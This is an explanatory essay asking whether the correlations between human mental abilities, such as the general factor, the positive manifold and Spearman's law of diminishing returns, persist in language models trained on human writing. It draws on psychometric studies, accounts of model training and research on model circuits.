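# Do human correlations between abilities persist in language models trained on human writing?

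## What does it mean for abilities to go together, in people and in language models?

Mental abilities go together in people. Someone who knows many words is usually better than average at unfamiliar puzzles too, and psychologists have measured this tendency for more than a century. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their competence by learning to predict text that people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether models that are better at one thing also tend to be better at others.

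Andrej Karpathy, one of the founding researchers of OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for the way language models excel at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes him as saying that people's knowledge and problem-solving, by contrast, are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together". Karpathy's original post, *Jagged Intelligence*, described models that could solve complex mathematics problems but misjudged which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, or counted only two r's in "barrier". He did not think these gaps were fundamental, and Metz reports that many of the weaknesses of that period have since disappeared. Melanie Mitchell, who works on artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, made a broader claim in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The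 Yale Review in June 2026, that one skill can often predict similar skills in people but not in AI systems.

Models' test scores seem to contradict this. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 language models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the usual human figure. Both views can still be right, because "abilities go together" has more than one meaning, and one can be true without another more easily in models than in people.

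### Correlation, the positive manifold and the general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose that six people take three tests (all the scores are invented):

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Ben | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Carla | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Dev | 9 | 5 | 7 |
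| Eva | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Finn | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The average on each test is 10. To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, take each person's distance from the average on both tests and multiply the two distances. Ana is 5 above on vocabulary and 3 above on arithmetic, which gives 15; Ben is 3 above and 1 below, which gives −3. The six products add up to 34. Had everyone scored exactly the same on both tests, the total would have been 70, so the correlation is 34/70, or 0.49. In general, for scores x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

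r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

A correlation of 1 means that the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that they lie on a falling straight line. Pattern puzzles correlate at 0.43 with each of the other two tests, so all three correlations are positive. When this is true of different mental tests across a whole population, psychologists call it the positive manifold. Individuals can still be exceptions, as Eva is, with her poor vocabulary and good puzzle scores.

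The general factor condenses such a set of correlations into a single dimension. Factor analysis, the usual method, gives each person one number, g, and each test a loading, which expresses how closely scores on that test follow g. With scores in standard units (distance from the average, divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread),

score on a test = loading × g + a remainder peculiar to that test.

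If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of about 0.70 for vocabulary, 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.61 for pattern puzzles reproduce all three correlations in the table. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for. The average of these squares, here 45%, is the share of the variance that researchers say the general factor "explains".

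The invented figures resemble the real ones. Charles Spearman discovered the pattern of positive correlations in 1904, and later researchers have consistently replicated it (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). John Carroll reanalyzed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor, and found positive correlations and a general factor in every one. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation between a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 50%. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, give a lower range for the correlations, 0.30 to 0.50. They explain that psychologists argued for decades over these intermediate values because only values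 near 1 would have established one general intelligence, and only values near 0 many separate ones.

These figures vary partly because of differences in method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 between four short tests given to volunteers in a large British health study. The general factor accounted for 40% of the variance in those tests. A principal component, a related summary that also includes some of the variance specific to each test, accounted for 55%. Anyone comparing a percentage for people with one for language models therefore has to check that both come from the same kind of calculation.

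*Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling* pools 599 tables of correlations from 137 test batteries. Verbal knowledge (vocabulary and comprehension) has a loading of 0.70 on the general factor, and reasoning (solving novel problems), which many of the tests measure with pictures instead of words, has a loading of 0.64. Multiplying these loadings gives the correlation that the general factor alone implies between a single verbal test and a single reasoning test, about 0.45. Indices that average several tests should correlate somewhat more strongly, since averaging cancels some of the measurement error. Mathematical skills correlate similarly with both abilities, on average at 0.52 with reasoning and 0.43 with verbal knowledge, in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 122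 test batteries.

A correlation of 0.45 is substantial for a population and weak as a guide to one person. If both abilities follow the usual bell curve, people one standard deviation above average in verbal skill will on average be a little under half a standard deviation above average in reasoning, and about three in ten of them will be below average in it. (Whether the relation keeps this strength among the very ablest is a separate matter.)

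The general factor also does not explain why the abilities correlate. Deary and colleagues regard it as a universal finding but say that its cause remains a mystery. It could reflect some real property of the brain that serves every task, but it could also arise without one. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling model, which dates to Godfrey Thomson in 1916. In this model, every test draws on many basic processes, and any two tests share some of them. This overlap produces positive correlations even if no single ability is common to all the tests. A general factor in the scores of language models would likewise not explain why those scores correlate.

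### How a language model gets its skills

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, language models are trained to imitate human writing. Developers gather an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and transcripts of videos. A training program shows the model a passage with the next word missing, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The Yale Review essay uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model will give "deserved" or "expected" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of the connections in its network, to make that word more probable. It repeats this procedure over the whole body of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

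Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right. The model is trained on a mistaken proof in a student's forum post in the same way as on a correct one in a textbook. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of document, but it is not yet an assistant that answers questions.

*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) describes the training stages that developers add. Supervised fine-tuning, in use since about 2022, trains the model on examples of good responses to requests. The model is still learning to imitate text, but from a much smaller and more select set. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model produces several responses, people pick the one they prefer, and training makes responses of that kind more likely. From 2025 developers added another major stage, reinforcement learning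 from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or computer code passes its tests.

This last stage departs furthest from imitation. The model tries a problem many times, and whatever led to correct answers becomes more likely, even if nobody wrote down a solution like it. Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), says that models in this training spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He credits the stage with most of the progress in capability during 2025. Metz notes, however, that reinforcement learning works less well in creative writing or philosophy, where good and bad are harder to tell apart.

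If a current model reasons far better than it writes, or the reverse, that alone does not show that imitation failed to reproduce the human correlation between the two skills, because later training may have improved one but not the other. To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers have to test models after pretraining and before any further training.

### Three meanings of the question

If we replace each person in the table of six people with a language model, the same arithmetic gives a **correlation across models**, which measures whether models that score higher on one skill also score higher on another. Ilić and Gignac measured this correlation. It is the closest counterpart to the positive manifold in people, except that companies build the models, often from one another's components, and choose what to train them on.

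A **profile** places one model's level on each skill on a human scale to show whether the levels are similar. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose subtracting the human average from the model's score and dividing by the human standard deviation. They illustrate this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model. It scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41% where people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

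Human correlations give a rough estimate of how unusual that gap would be in a person. If two abilities correlate at 0.45 and follow the bell curve, about four people in a thousand have a gap of at least three standard deviations between them. The successor model, Gemini 3 Pro, has a gap of 1.8 standard deviations on the same two tests, and about eight people in a hundred would have a gap at least that large. Two tests are far too few to characterize a model, and the comparison groups differ, since people who enter mathematics competitions are much better at mathematics than the public. But the calculation shows that an uneven profile can still fall within the human range.

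Morris and colleagues acknowledge that no one is equally good at everything. In an interview quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans*, Karpathy also concedes that people have some jaggedness, though much less than language models ("although they definitely have some"). The newsletter suggests that people may be just as jagged as the models, citing the years Isaac Newton spent on alchemy. This is weak evidence, because what someone chooses to study doesn't measure how well they reason. The moderate size of the correlations between human abilities is better evidence that unevenness is common in people.

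The remaining meaning has no obvious counterpart in people. A pretrained model has learned from millions of writers and can continue a text in the manner of any of them. Researchers can therefore put the same logic puzzle in two documents, one written precisely and with a large vocabulary and the other full of clumsy sentences, and test whether the model solves it more often in the first. If it does, there is a **correlation across imitated writers**, meaning that signs of the author's strength in one skill change how well the model performs at another. The model's parameters are identical in both runs, so any difference must come from the text it was given.

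An invented case shows how far these can diverge. Three models have the following levels, in standard deviations above or below the human average:

| Model | Verbal skill | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| C | +3 | 0 |

Across the models the correlation is perfect, because each step up in verbal skill comes with an equal step up in reasoning. Yet every model's profile is badly uneven, with verbal skill three standard deviations above reasoning. Suppose also that model C solves 50 puzzles out of 100 whether the surrounding text is elegant or barely literate. Then there is no correlation across the writers it imitates. Conversely, a dozen models might all score within a tenth of a standard deviation of +2 on both skills, differing only by chance. Their profiles would be almost level, but the correlation across the models would be close to zero.

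Karpathy's remark about language models concerns the profile of abilities within one model. His remark about people combines two claims, that abilities correlate across people and that they grow together in a child. The positive manifold is evidence only for the first. Mitchell's claim is also about a single model, but at a finer grain. She argues that success on one problem is a poor guide to success on a similar one. A high correlation across models refutes neither Mitchell's claim nor Karpathy's remark about models. If every model in a sample fails a task that people find easy, the models do not differ on that task, so it cannot lower the correlation.

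## Do verbal skill and reasoning still go together among the ablest people?

People with outstanding verbal skill (here, vocabulary and comprehension) are usually well above average in reasoning, but few are outstanding in it. This would be true even if the correlation between the two were as strong at the top as elsewhere. Some psychologists also argue that the correlation is weaker at the top, but that claim needs separate evidence.

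### Why the best in one skill are seldom the best in another

The usual model for two correlated skills is the bivariate normal distribution, in which each skill follows a bell curve and the correlation ρ fixes how tightly they are linked. For people who are x standard deviations above average in one skill, levels in the other also follow a bell curve, with

average = ρx and standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²).

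If verbal skill and reasoning correlate at 0.5, people 3 standard deviations above the mean in verbal skill, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning. Their reasoning levels vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.87. About 4% of them also reach 3 in reasoning, which is 1.73 of these smaller standard deviations above their average, and by symmetry another 4% are below the population mean. If the correlation is 0.7, they average 2.1 in reasoning, and about 10% reach 3.

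| Level in one skill | Expected level in the other (ρ = 0.5) | Chance of matching the first (ρ = 0.5) | Expected level in the other (ρ = 0.7) | Chance of matching the first (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.0 | 12% | 1.4 | 20% |
| +3 | 1.5 | 4% | 2.1 | 10% |
| +4 | 2.0 | 1% | 2.8 | 5% |

The human correlation is about 0.45, so the columns for 0.5 are more realistic. In a population of a million, about 1,350 people would be at least 3 standard deviations above average in verbal skill, and about as many in reasoning. About 80 people would be in both groups, compared with two if the skills were unrelated. So most people in one top group would not be in the other, though they would be about 45 times as likely to be in it as a random person.

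*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, made this point well known. Most of its examples come from sport. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were very good but not the best of their time, and thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional basketball player don't play professionally. Lewis thinks that trade-offs, such as very tall players being less agile, are common but that the pattern can arise without them.

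In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are 3 above. The ten are richer on average, but with only ten of them, probably none is also exceptionally conscientious. Several of the 500 will be, and the richest person is likely to be one of them. The same argument applies to verbal skill if we think of it as depending partly on whatever it shares with reasoning and partly on other things, such as how much someone reads. Lewis also writes that if one measure accounts for half the variance in another, someone 4 standard deviations above average on the first should be only 2 above on the second. The correct figure is 2.8, because accounting for half the variance means a correlation of 0.71. His figure of 2 would be right for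 a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for a quarter of the variance.

Selecting people by ability can also weaken the correlation between verbal skill and reasoning. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in the whole population and we test only people at least 2 standard deviations above average in verbal skill. Among them the correlation will be about 0.19, because their verbal scores hardly differ. If we choose people by their total score, the correlation can become negative, since anyone with a modest score in one skill needs a high score in the other to be selected. A commenter on Lewis's essay gives the example of American colleges, where students' verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT entrance test can be negatively correlated within a college and positively correlated overall.

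The best-known evidence on very able young people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Children of about 12 took the SAT, a test meant for school leavers. In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 participants from the top 1% of ability, whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. Participants with higher total scores had more creative accomplishments, and the difference between their mathematical and verbal scores predicted the field. Those relatively stronger in mathematics were more likely to obtain patents or tenure in science, while those relatively stronger in verbal skill were more likely to publish novels or obtain tenure in the humanities. So uneven profiles at this level are real and have lasting consequences. But the study doesn't show that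 the underlying correlation is weaker among the able, because children could qualify with a high score in either subject, which alone makes uneven profiles more common in the group.

*Beyond the Total Score* found much less unevenness among candidates for Mawhiba, Saudi Arabia's programme for gifted students. Candidates who did well in one of the test's four areas usually did well in the others, and the groups the analysis identified differed mainly in overall level. But many of these candidates came from the middle of the range, and correlations are stronger when the range of ability is wider.

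### Do the correlations themselves weaken at high ability?

Charles Spearman found that test scores correlated more strongly among children with special educational needs than among other children. Psychologists call this weakening of correlations as ability rises Spearman's law of diminishing returns, or ability differentiation. If it holds, the calculation above overestimates how closely verbal skill and reasoning go together among the ablest people, because it assumes the same correlation at every level of ability.

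Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from a century of research. On average, correlations between tests and the tests' loadings on the general factor were lower in abler groups. The size of this effect hardly changed over the century. A later review, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), included only methodologically sound studies, 51 in total, with 264,300 participants. Most of the results also supported Spearman's law, in both children and adults, and the effects were large enough to matter in practice.

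*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes an older study in which researchers divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then compared how strongly seven other tests were correlated in each group. A single principal component accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If all the correlations within each group were equal, they would be about 0.34 for the low scorers and 0.26 for the high scorers. Dividing a sample in half lowers correlations in both halves, but it would lower them equally if the scores were bivariate normal, so the gap needs another explanation.

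Other results are weaker. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at 7, 9 and 10. The first component accounted for more variance in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, analyzed tests that 17,979 American children took up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. Scores rose more slowly with general ability among abler children in 26 of 34 cases, mostly by a small amount. The slowing was still clear in mathematics in fifth grade, but there was none from third grade on in reading and vocabulary, the closest measure of verbal skill.

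A more basic objection is that the tests may create the effect. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, complained that many supporting studies compared people with IQs below 78 with everyone else and used tests that distinguished poorly between test-takers. If most questions are easy, able people score near the maximum, which hides the differences between them that would have produced a correlation.

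Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, showed how hard this is to rule out. They simulated one set of scores in which correlations weakened with ability and two in which they did not, of which one imitated a test with too many easy questions and the other an uneven selection of people. A standard modern method detected declining loadings in all three. When they rescaled the unevenly selected scores to fit a bell curve, a routine step, the result closely resembled the genuine effect. They also point out that only a little more than half of the studies in the 2017 meta-analysis directly confirmed Spearman's hypothesis. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) still describes the evidence as inconclusive.

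The correlation seems likely to weaken modestly among the ablest people, though part of the measured effect probably comes from the tests. This would make little difference to how well they can be expected to reason. If the correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.5, someone 3 standard deviations above average in verbal skill would be expected to be 1.2 above average in reasoning instead of 1.5, and their chance of reaching 3 would drop from about 4% to 2.5%. Most of these studies compare broad groups, such as the upper and lower halves of a sample, so they offer little direct evidence about people that far from the average.

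### Why do human abilities correlate at all?

The rival explanations fit the human data about equally well, but they have different implications for a system without a human brain or childhood.

The oldest explanation for why human abilities correlate is that a single capacity affects performance on every mental task. Finding a general factor doesn't confirm this, because any set of all-positive correlations mathematically produces one (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). If the explanation is right, a machine would show the human pattern only if it also had a general capacity. Its verbal skill and reasoning should then improve together even when it has been trained in only one of them.

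Kovacs and Conway's process-overlap theory develops Thomson's sampling model. It gives the main role to executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and shut out distractions. Memorizing a list of words requires little of these processes. Reading a series of sentences while remembering the last word of each requires much more, and performance on this kind of task predicts reasoning better. Weak executive processes are a bottleneck, because someone who loses track of the task will fail whether it involves words or shapes. People without this weakness are limited mainly by their skill in the particular domain, so the theory also accounts for diminishing returns. When researchers simulated scores based on the theory, the scores still fit a model with a strong general factor.

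On this account, a machine's skills would correlate to the extent that its tasks share components that limit its performance. A machine whose attention never lapsed would lack the human bottleneck, but its abilities would still correlate if it had another, such as difficulty keeping many steps in order.

In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as they help each other grow. For example, a child who reads better learns more mathematics from a textbook. If the theory is right, the correlations should strengthen during childhood. Blum and Holling found that correlations increase with age, but Bardach and colleagues found no consistent trend between kindergarten and fifth grade, and the 2022 review found only a negligible increase in adolescents. The same process could occur in a language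 model if progress in one skill during training makes another easier to learn. Correlations should then be weak early in training and grow as it continues.

Raymond Cattell's investment theory also concerns development, but in it the influence runs mainly from reasoning to knowledge. People use reasoning to acquire knowledge, including vocabulary, so a large vocabulary is partly a record of good reasoning in the past. What each person learns also depends on interest and opportunity, which should make particular skills more distinct over time. Bardach and colleagues found this in their sample, where the part of the mathematics scores specific to mathematics was close to zero at the start of kindergarten and substantial by fourth grade. This theory gives the clearest reason to expect machines to differ from people. A person who meets a new word a few times has to work out what it means, but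 a system that has seen the word in thousands of sentences may learn it without much reasoning. Its vocabulary would then be a poor guide to how well it reasons.

Genes partly explain why abilities correlate in people. *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits* (de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues, 2021) analyzed seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, each taken by between 11,263 and 331,679 people. The scores correlated at 0.23 on average, but the genetic influences on them correlated at 0.53. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance across the tests, ranging from 9% for reaction time to 95% for a test of switching between two sequences. These results are compatible with every explanation above, since a gene could affect one general capacity, a process that many tasks share, or one ability that then helps the others.

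Schooling could have a similar effect, because good schools teach children both to read and to calculate. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found that correlations between abilities weakened in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while scores rose. A population's genes barely change in 13 years, so the strength of the correlations must also depend on something else. Language models have no genes, but developers may give some models more training in everything, which would have much the same effect as good schooling. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, raises the possibility that language models' scores correlate because the models learn from overlapping text, not because of a shared mechanism.

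### Reasoning without language

Brain injury can separate language from reasoning almost completely. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, may be unable to form a sentence or understand one. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain and severely impaired grammar. All three could still solve arithmetic problems with brackets and subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters.

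Varley and the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko reviewed such cases in 2016. They describe people with almost no remaining language who can solve logic problems, work out what someone else is thinking and find their way around. Brain imaging of healthy adults provides similar evidence. The areas that respond strongly when someone understands a sentence do not respond strongly to arithmetic or to holding information in memory.

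Language ability in these studies means being able to use language at all, a much lower bar than the vocabulary and comprehension tests in the rest of this section. Even so, the cases rule out one simple explanation of the human correlation, that adults reason using their language system and so reason only as well as it works. The same genes or schooling could still improve two separate systems and make the abilities correlate across people. The patients had also learned arithmetic and logic years before their injuries, while their language was intact, so their cases don't show whether those skills could have developed without it.

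## Why might training on human writing preserve these correlations, or lose them?

Language models have no genes or childhood, so some of the reasons abilities correlate in people cannot apply to them. If verbal skill (here, quality of expression) and reasoning still correlate in models, there are three main explanations with different implications.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The **shared-ability explanation** is that models' skills rise together because they all depend on one underlying ability. For example, a model that can keep track of many details at once should write more coherent essays and more reliable proofs. If this explanation is right, extra training in reasoning alone should improve a model's prose, and reasoning and writing skill should correlate even across models whose developers had different priorities.

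According to the **parallel-training explanation**, skills rise together because developers supply data and training for each of them at once. For example, a company with a larger budget can buy more novels and more mathematics texts. If so, the correlation should weaken or vanish among models whose developers invested in one skill and neglected the other.

The **writer-inheritance explanation** is that a model's skills correlate because they correlated in the people whose text it learned to predict. It mainly concerns correlations within a single model, and it implies a rough size for the effect. Suppose a passage shows its author to be 2 standard deviations above average in verbal skill. Since verbal skill and reasoning have a correlation of about 0.45 in humans, the best guess is that the author is 0.9 standard deviations above average in reasoning. A model that can reason at that level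 should do so when it continues the passage, and should reason less well when it continues a clumsily written one.

| Explanation | Across models | One model's profile | Across imitated writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ability | Skills correlate, whatever each developer emphasized | Skills rise together, though not necessarily to the same human level | No difference expected |
| Parallel training | Skills correlate only if developers trained both | Follows the supply of data and training | No difference expected |
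| Writer inheritance | No correlation expected, since models learn from much the same writers | Resembles the profile of the imitated writer | Reasoning improves with signs of verbal skill |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A pretrained model might reason better after an elegant passage because of its training text, while abilities might correlate across models because some developers have larger budgets than others.

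### Why good prediction may require ability

The case for writer inheritance starts from the fact that a model predicts better if it can tell how able the writer is. Imagine a body of text in which half the writers are careful and get a certain kind of sum right 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and get it right 50% of the time. With no clue about the writer, the best prediction is that the right answer will follow with a probability of 70%. But the preceding sentences usually contain clues, and a good predictor combines them with what it has learned about each kind of writer:

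P(right answer | passage) = Σ P(kind of writer | passage) × P(right answer | kind of writer).

Suppose careful writers get 90% of sums right and careless writers get 50%. If the style of a passage makes it 90% likely that the writer is careful, the probability of a right answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%. If the style makes it 90% likely that the writer is careless, the probability is 54%. A model that has learned to predict this text well will therefore do sums better after a careful passage, even though nobody trained it to connect prose with arithmetic.

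The model can do this only if it can determine the right answer in both cases, so prediction also creates pressure to learn the skill itself. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for the web to contain each product often enough to memorize, so a model that reliably predicts what follows "4,817 × 3,296 =" has to calculate in some way. Shortcuts, such as working out the last digit and the approximate size, can give it part of the answer. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, cite research suggesting that models often do arithmetic with rules of thumb like these instead of a general procedure.

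### Predicting people without being like them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a model trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list on the web that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting it has to factor the product, which is impractical for large enough numbers even with the best known methods.

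Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, which the scientists may not have foreseen. Authors spend hours on passages that a model has to predict one word at a time. Predicting which mistake someone will make may take more understanding than making it, so a model that reproduces a weak student's errors isn't necessarily weak itself. Training therefore continues to reward improvement after the model has passed the human level.

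In most replies, commenters accept this conclusion but doubt that much else follows. One commenter pointed out that human brains also learn by predicting what the senses will report, and that one can infer little about how capable people are from the fact that this task has no upper limit either. (A later essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes the same comparison.) On this view, the important question is which predictions are worth the effort for a system with limited resources. The easiest way to predict a systematic human error may be to reproduce the process that led to it, in which case a predictor with limited resources would work much like an imitator.

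Another reply compares prediction to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which players see an encrypted version of their opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the code, so in one sense the game is extremely hard. But a program that wins a third of its games, the rate expected from chance, hasn't learned to break the code. Similarly, the difficulty of perfect prediction doesn't show what an actual model has learned.

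A third commenter asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in the computation it uses to predict human writing, or in the predicted text itself. If a model solves a problem best when it continues a person's step-by-step reasoning, it is using steps it copied from people, so human patterns of strength and weakness are more likely to carry over than if it had found its own methods.

Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim of a human ceiling. His argument does refute it, but gives no reason to expect a human profile. Prediction rewards every skill that reduces error, even if the skills don't reach similar human levels. A model could write better than any novelist, reason like an average adult and still predict text very well. Yudkowsky also wrote that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking as people do, which, if anything, makes a human profile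 less likely. A reviewer of the essay added in 2024 that the question of what text prediction alone can achieve was becoming academic, since developers now also use synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The question still matters here because a model could inherit the correlations from writers only through human text.

### Style accounts for most of the prediction error

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program measures the error on each token in nats, as −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 40%, the error is 0.92 nats. Raising the probability to 66% reduces the error by 0.5 nats, to 0.42.

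In an invented example, a proof has 1,000 tokens. Better command of mathematical style (the usual phrases, notation and grammar) lowers a model's loss by 0.5 nats on each of 990 tokens, or 495 nats in all. The other 10 tokens contain the key step. A model that finds this step raises the probability of each from 5% to 61%, which lowers the loss by 2.5 nats per token, or 25 in all. Style accounts for 95% of the total reduction, even though the reduction per token is five times as large for the key step. A small or briefly trained model will probably learn the style and miss the step.

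The step also matters more than the saving suggests. During training, the model predicts each token from the author's text before it, so even if it fails to predict the key step, it can continue from the author's version. When it writes its own proof, it has to produce the step itself. If the proof fails unless all ten key tokens are right, and the model has a 61% chance of getting each one right, it will succeed less than 1% of the time. Reducing its total error on those tokens by another 5 nats, a tiny fraction of the error on the whole proof, would make it succeed every time. Two models with almost the same prediction error could therefore differ greatly in their ability to prove things.

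This argument applies more to the order in which a model learns than to the final result, because once the model has mastered style, any further improvement in prediction has to come from elsewhere, including reasoning. It also treats style and reasoning as more separate than they are, since choosing between "therefore" and "however" can depend on following the text's reasoning.

Early language models did not need human-level reasoning to predict text better than people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29% of the time on average. Seven who made more than 500 guesses each did no better. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of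 GPT-3's size, beat every participant. Yet some people still outperformed the models of the time on a test of competition mathematics. The gap in prediction shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They could not tell whether this was because people were unused to the way models divide text or because the selection of words favored people in some other way.

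### Knowing a language and thinking with it

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known account of why language and thought might separate. It distinguishes **formal linguistic competence**, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from **functional linguistic competence**, which is using the language to do things in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and not "is". Functional competence draws on abilities that are not specific to language, and the paper discusses four: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a changing situation, and understanding other people.

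Mahowald and colleagues warn against the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. When we hear fluent sentences, we assume that a thinking person produced them, because until recently that was always so. They argue that learning to predict words is enough to master formal competence but not necessarily functional competence. One model that learned from about as much text as a child hears scored 86% on a grammar test, close to the human 89%. GPT-3, which learned from far more text, could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Later models have overcome that weakness, and Mahowald and colleagues never claimed that it would last. They accept that a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from text, because text contains so much information about the world.

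Their distinction differs somewhat from the one that human test scores measure. Nearly every adult has formal competence in a native language, so it varies too little between people to correlate much with anything. The vocabulary and comprehension tests that do correlate with reasoning require much more than formal competence. A model with perfect grammar and poor reasoning would therefore show that fluent grammar tells us as little about a model's reasoning as it does about a person's, not that the human correlation no longer held.

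Studies of models during training support the claim that models learn linguistic form first. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a model began to write well-formed prose after between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, with no matching jump in its scores for mathematics, knowledge and common sense. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares models of different sizes from one family, Pythia. Grammar improves early and then levels off, while a combined score for functional skill (physical common sense, tracking situations and detecting absurdities) lags behind. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model scores 0.824 for grammar and 0.757 for functional skill. This small gap doesn't show that the model's grammar is closer to the human level than its functional skill, because the tests differ in difficulty and have no human benchmark. The same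 study found no sign that the link between prediction and functional skill weakens as models grow. Models that predicted text better tended to have higher functional scores (a correlation of 0.68), but with only six models this could easily be chance.

Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction partly on evidence that the adult brain processes language and reasoning separately, and suggest that models may need a similar division. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults do not imply that language and thought developed separately. The same objection applies to the studies of aphasia.

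Researchers can test whether models have such a division, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) proposed. Kisako and colleagues did so for grammar and arithmetic in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for each task's circuit, the small set of connections inside the model that accounts for most of its performance on that task. To find it, they used pairs of prompts with different right answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the model's output. They then measured how many connections two circuits shared, and whether the circuit for one task could perform the other.

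The circuits for language and arithmetic were largely separate, and which ones were used depended more on the kind of task than on the symbols. A sum used similar circuits whether it was written in digits or in words, but calculating an expression used different circuits from spelling it out.

This counts against one version of the shared-ability explanation, in which the same circuits produce both grammar and calculation. Other versions could still hold, because separate circuits could depend on something in common, such as the size of the network or how efficiently it learns. In humans, the brain systems for language and reasoning are largely separate, yet the two abilities correlate across people. The tasks were also simple, with sums of only three terms, and may not represent harder reasoning.

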